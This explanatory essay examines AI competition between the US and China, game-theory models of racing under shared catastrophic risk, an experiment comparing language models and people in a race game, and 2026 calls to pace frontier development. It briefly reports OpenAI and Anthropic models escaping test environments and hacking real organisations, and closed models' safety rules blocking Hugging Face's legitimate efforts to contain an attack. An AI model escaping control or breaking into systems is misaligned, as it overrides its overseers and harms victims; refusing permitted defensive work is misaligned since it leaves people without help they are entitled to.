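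Some users choose open-weight models because nobody can withdraw or restrict them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to use closed models to contain the attack, but their safety rules blocked its requests, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead.

Some Chinese developers now try to earn more from their open-weight models by requiring large commercial users to negotiate a licence, which could make the models less attractive. Customers who switched from an American model to a Chinese one can also switch again just as easily. Goujon and colleagues expect the Chinese government to try to use the models' popularity to sell Chinese applications, devices and data centres, which are harder to replace.

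### Different leaders in different layers

Goujon and colleagues divided the whole industry into eight layers and gave each side a score from 0 to 4, calculated mainly from market shares. Their "other G7+" group includes Japan, the European Union, Britain, South Korea and Taiwan.

| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
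| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity equipment | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The United States is far ahead in cloud infrastructure and applications, America's allies in semiconductors, and China in raw materials and devices. China scores slightly higher for models, but the score also reflects adoption, so it doesn't show that Chinese models are better. Since 2023, every model that has set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months.

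A lead in one part of the AI industry often depends on suppliers in another. American companies design most advanced AI chips, but foreign factories make them with Dutch and Japanese equipment. By one estimate, Tesla's humanoid robot would cost $46,000 with Chinese parts and $131,000 without them. China will probably have more electricity for data centres in 2030 than the United States and all its allies combined, but its current AI chips need about 2.5 times as much power for the same work.

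These scores can't be added up to find an overall winner, because a small layer can stop the others. A shortage of the germanium used in fibre-optic cables, for example, could delay new data centres. The table also groups America's allies with it as one side, although Korean, Japanese and American companies compete with each other and their governments often disagree. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever has the best model will control the whole industry.

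### Inventing a technology and spreading it

A country may gain more from using AI widely than from inventing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), using the history of *general-purpose technologies*, which many industries can use. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the largest industrial power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American manufacturing, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. In the late 20th century Japan overtook the United States in parts of electronics, but American companies used computers more widely.

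Suppose AI raises the output of every company that adopts it by 10%. The country that invents it starts using it a year before a second country, but another 3% of its companies adopt it each year, compared with 6% in the second country. Ten years after the first country starts, 30% of its companies use AI, compared with 54% in the second. If all companies are the same size, AI has raised total output by 3% in the first country and 5.4% in the second. The second country gains more despite starting later because its companies adopt AI faster.

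China's AI+ programme follows a similar logic. It aims for AI agents, devices and applications to reach more than 70% of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, though Goujon and colleagues consider these targets vague. China's weak software industry may slow the programme. No Chinese company earns more than $1 billion a year from business software sold by subscription, while 37 American companies do.

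Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases, and AI could be different. Unlike the steam engine, AI can help to build better versions of itself. Earlier technologies also took decades to spread, which gave countries time to catch up. The theory is about long-term economic power, but a short lead in a military technology might matter before the economic effects do.

### What a lead is worth to developers, adopters and states

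Frontier developers have good reason to fear falling behind. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a model that costs between $100 million and $1 billion to train must reach annualized sales of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to recover that cost. A developer that is late with a new model loses customers quickly. But it can win them back with a better one, as Anthropic did from OpenAI, so a company that can still raise money can survive being a few months behind. Leading in development secures a place among the few large sellers rather than permanent control of the market, and a developer has to keep spending to hold that place. That would change if one developer's private models sped up its research so much that its rivals could no longer catch up.

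Most adopters have much less to fear, because they can buy the leader's model without building one themselves and replace it when a better one appears. Waiting can even save them money. A system that costs $130,000 a year to run and saves $100,000 loses money today, but after a 13-fold fall in price it would cost $10,000, for a net saving of $90,000. If a system already saves more than it costs, waiting a year loses a year of net savings. Waiting also delays the slow work of preparing data and training staff, which is still necessary when models are cheaper. The sensible response to a rival's AI project is therefore to prepare early and keep the choice of model open, rather than to sign a long contract with whichever developer is ahead.

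Whether a state needs to lead depends on what it wants from AI. A government that wants economic growth can get most of it from models that others have built, provided it has reliable access to them. Few countries could lead in all eight layers anyway. Hacking is the clearest case where leading matters, because a country with the best model can find flaws in other countries' software before they can find and fix them. Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese security company 360, calls this "one-way transparency". Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, and catching up later does little to help a government whose power grid is exposed in the meantime.

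## How belief in a race affects attempts to slow down

A developer that falls behind loses customers, so one that wants to go slower has good reason to want its rivals to slow down too. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

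### A shared disaster drops out of the comparison

One might expect fear of a catastrophe to slow everybody down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, explains why it may not. Two developers can each deploy a very powerful AI system at a cost of *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe, and whoever deployed first gets its whole value, *V*. Otherwise a disaster costs each developer *D*, no matter who caused it. A developer's expected payoffs are:

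- if it deploys first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- if it waits and its rival deploys: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The difference is *pV* − *I*, which does not contain *D*.

Suppose a system is worth 100 and has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and a disaster would cost each developer 1,000. Deploying first is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, while waiting as the other developer deploys is worth −200. Each developer therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If a disaster cost 10,000, the payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000, so going first would still be better by 70. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of system values in which developers deploy despite an expected loss. When a disaster costs 1,000, that range is 12.5 to 262.5.

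This result holds only if a developer that waits is certain its rival will deploy. Tan justifies the assumption by saying the race is already under way. But if the rival might hold back too, the size of the disaster matters again. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys. Waiting is then worth −200*q*, which is better than −130 whenever *q* is below 65%. With a disaster of 10,000, waiting is better unless *q* is above 96.5%. A worse disaster therefore encourages restraint, except among developers who are sure their rival will deploy. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches a similar conclusion for developers who have not yet started racing.

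Developers who trust themselves more than their rivals have an extra reason to hurry. If a developer thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, waiting is worth −300 instead of −200. Tan calls the difference of 100 a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may be the most eager to finish first. Both developers can have this reason to hurry, since each can believe it is the more careful one.

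Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A regulator could require a deposit from any developer that wants to deploy, and keep the money if the developer deploys without an independent safety certificate. To make a developer as cautious as someone who counted both sides' losses, the penalty would have to be 2*D*, or 2,000 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller penalty would also help, and anything above 350 would prevent deployment here. In Tan's formula, developers pay the penalty only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If they lost the deposit every time they deployed without a certificate, a fifth of that sum would be enough.

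Rivals could also promise to share the winnings, an arrangement known as a windfall clause. In this example, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the system's value for the full effect.

The model has two identical developers who would suffer equally from a disaster. If there is no disaster, the loser of the race gets almost nothing. That assumption fits a decisive military advantage better than the market for AI models, where developers have lost the lead and stayed in business. Tan also assumes that safety improves with time but does not work out how long a developer should wait.

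### When restraint can hold

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that respond to each other. Each firm advances until it chooses to stop for good, and advancing risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the added risk outweighs the added profit. A firm is willing to stop there because its rival, seeing it stop, would also prefer to stop.

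The point at which these firms stop may still be very dangerous. They care only about their own profits, so if further development raises profit at a rate of 50% a year, they stop only when the risk of disaster also reaches a rate of 50% a year.

Restraint is harder when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, or suspects that the rival will never stop. If the delay is too long, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone. If trust is too low, the firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium.

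Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help, because each firm is then tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with rates read as yearly, each of two firms sees a one-in-twelve chance that the other is rational. They can stop together if detection takes two and a half years on average, but not if it takes one year. Stopping becomes possible again when detection takes less than about seven months, since one firm can then stop first and expect a rational rival to follow. A one-in-twelve chance is enough only because the example is extremely dangerous, with disaster arriving at a rate of 100% a year.

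*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and AI poses a risk only while it is ahead of that research. "Pacing" means keeping AI level with safety research.

Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers that profit by 30%, and safety research moves half as fast as AI can. The paper's formulas then give two limits for the yearly rate of disaster: (1 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.3) = 10% and (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 25%.

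| Rate of disaster when AI is ahead of safety research | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing |
| 10–25% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 25% a year | Pacing |

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so a belief that everyone is racing can be enough to keep them racing. If safety research moved at 90% of AI's top speed, the limits would fall to 2% and 5%, because firms would give up less growth by slowing to match it. Restraint would also be easier if firms cared about harm to other people as well as their own lost profits.

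### People and language models in a simplified race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with people in a game about choosing between safety and speed in a race. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han with 341 participants. In each round, two players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a player forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earns more money in that round. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end wins 100, or the two split it if they are tied.

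A winner may then lose everything. The probability is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The table gives a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length, if each player makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
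|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, choosing Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, but at 60% and 90% it does so only if the rival also chooses Unsafe.

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. They chose it more often when their opponent had just chosen it and when they were behind. The amount of risk they had accepted in an earlier gambling task barely predicted their choices, and Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% treatments.

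The language models ranged from 17% Unsafe for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model's games varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns, and people's games included all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe ones. Races with three to five players showed no steady trend as the number of players grew.

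These percentages are weak evidence of how cautious a model would be elsewhere. When the researchers told models to play as a risk-seeking executive instead of a risk-averse one, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model may also misunderstand the game. Qwen2.5-7B, which they tested separately, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race.

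The results from human participants are more useful here because they suggest that people become reckless in response to a reckless rival. But the participants were not running AI companies. The setback in the game also hurts only the winner, so the experiment doesn't test Tan's claim about disasters that hurt everyone.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. Something like a warning shot happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A developer can therefore stop alone, at least for a while. But pausing to deal with a security breach is a much smaller sacrifice than giving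 up a place among the leaders, and Altman described a broader slowdown only as something "we may have to" do.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026).

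The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI's response also places the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future" and treats it as a task for the world rather than for one company (reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In Congress, Gottheimer endorsed the letter and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

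Amodei went further in September and called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump, who gave an assurance in September that America was leading China and would continue to do so.

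On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

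The subscribers have some reason for suspicion, since developers that agreed to release models less often could save money at their customers' expense. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies. But American law generally targets agreements between competitors, and the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* don't need one, because each slows down when it sees the other doing so. Real companies would probably have to discuss what counts as slowing down and who checks it, and the lawsuit makes that conversation riskier. If a government set the terms, that would remove much of this problem.

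Companies have also mentioned competitors in their safety policies. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had included a similar footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, arguing that a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace.

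The footnote applies Tan's reasoning to a real policy and has the same weakness. If one unsafe system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, two independent ones have a 19% chance of causing at least one, so the second developer nearly doubles the risk. The second developer would add little risk only if the first system had already made a disaster very likely.

### The arguments for and against racing

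*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing before arguing against it. The case depends on four assumptions: developers can build AGI soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, it matters greatly who that is, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. People who favour racing add that having AGI early is better because it could cure diseases and make everyone richer. They also argue that slower development would slow safety research, because researchers need very capable models to learn how to control them.

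Many people in the industry argue on safety grounds that the more careful developer or country should lead. Tan notes that Amodei has defended building frontier models as a way to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a leader can also use its head start to slow down at a dangerous moment.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If nobody races, each side gets 3 points. A lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Racing is then better whatever the other side does. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters, but adjusting them shows how a shared risk affects the choice. Suppose any race, even with only one racer, does 2 points of expected damage to each side. A lone racer now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get if nobody raced. Against a rival that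 is racing, joining in gives 0 and staying out gives −2. Racing is now worthwhile only for a side that expects the other to race. If a second racer added more than 2 points of further damage to each side, staying out would be better even against a rival that is racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several forms the damage could take: AI that escapes human control, misuse by whoever controls it, a war to stop a rival from getting it first, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as they are told. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one doesn't rule out the others. Rendall and colleagues add that a race could tempt governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. It could also make them quicker to fire in a crisis if they feared, even mistakenly, that a rival's AI was about to find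 their submarines.

The point about safety research is a fair objection to stopping all development, but developers don't have to race to do that research. A developer can learn a great deal by spending longer on each model before training the next.

The argument that careful developers should lead is hard to assess because any leader can make it. Gottheimer says that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped and hacked real organisations, so a developer that worries about safety can still have serious accidents. The argument also works only if the leader uses its lead to be cautious, and a company that may relax its safeguards when a less careful rival catches up can promise that only while it is comfortably ahead.

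Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and point out that a country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does. There is little public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, which supports their view. However, the best Chinese models are only months behind, so America could still lose its lead if it paused for long. The case for racing is stronger between countries than between American companies, because the US government could slow all American developers with one law, and nobody has that power over both the US and Chinese governments.

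### Where verification would change the calculation

Monitoring affects the decision mainly by changing what each side expects of the other. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 1,000, a developer should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 65%. Inspections would change its decision if they lowered that estimate from 80% to 50%, but not if they lowered it from 95% to 80%.

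Fudenberg and Koh show that secrecy about unreleased models matters most at intermediate levels of risk. If the firms in the table above discount future profits by 25% a year and the rate of disaster is 12% a year, pacing fails once a firm can hide its progress for more than about 11 months. At a disaster rate of 20%, the limit is almost six years. Below 10%, the firms race even if they can see all of each other's progress, and above 25%, pacing can survive any delay in discovering it. Outside evaluators who work within the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models.

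Tan expects monitoring to help most while both sides are far from building an AI system that would decide the race. A leader that knows its rival is years away from such a system can take time over safety. When one side gets close, learning this may alarm the other into deploying an unsafe system before it loses, so Tan would combine verification with a promise to share the gains.

Verification between countries would be harder. Tan suggests monitoring computing hardware and requiring independent safety audits. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Inspectors could probably confirm that a known data centre had stopped a large training run. They would have much more trouble showing that a rival had not found a way to train the same model with fewer chips, and a government that feared this would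 still have a reason to hurry.
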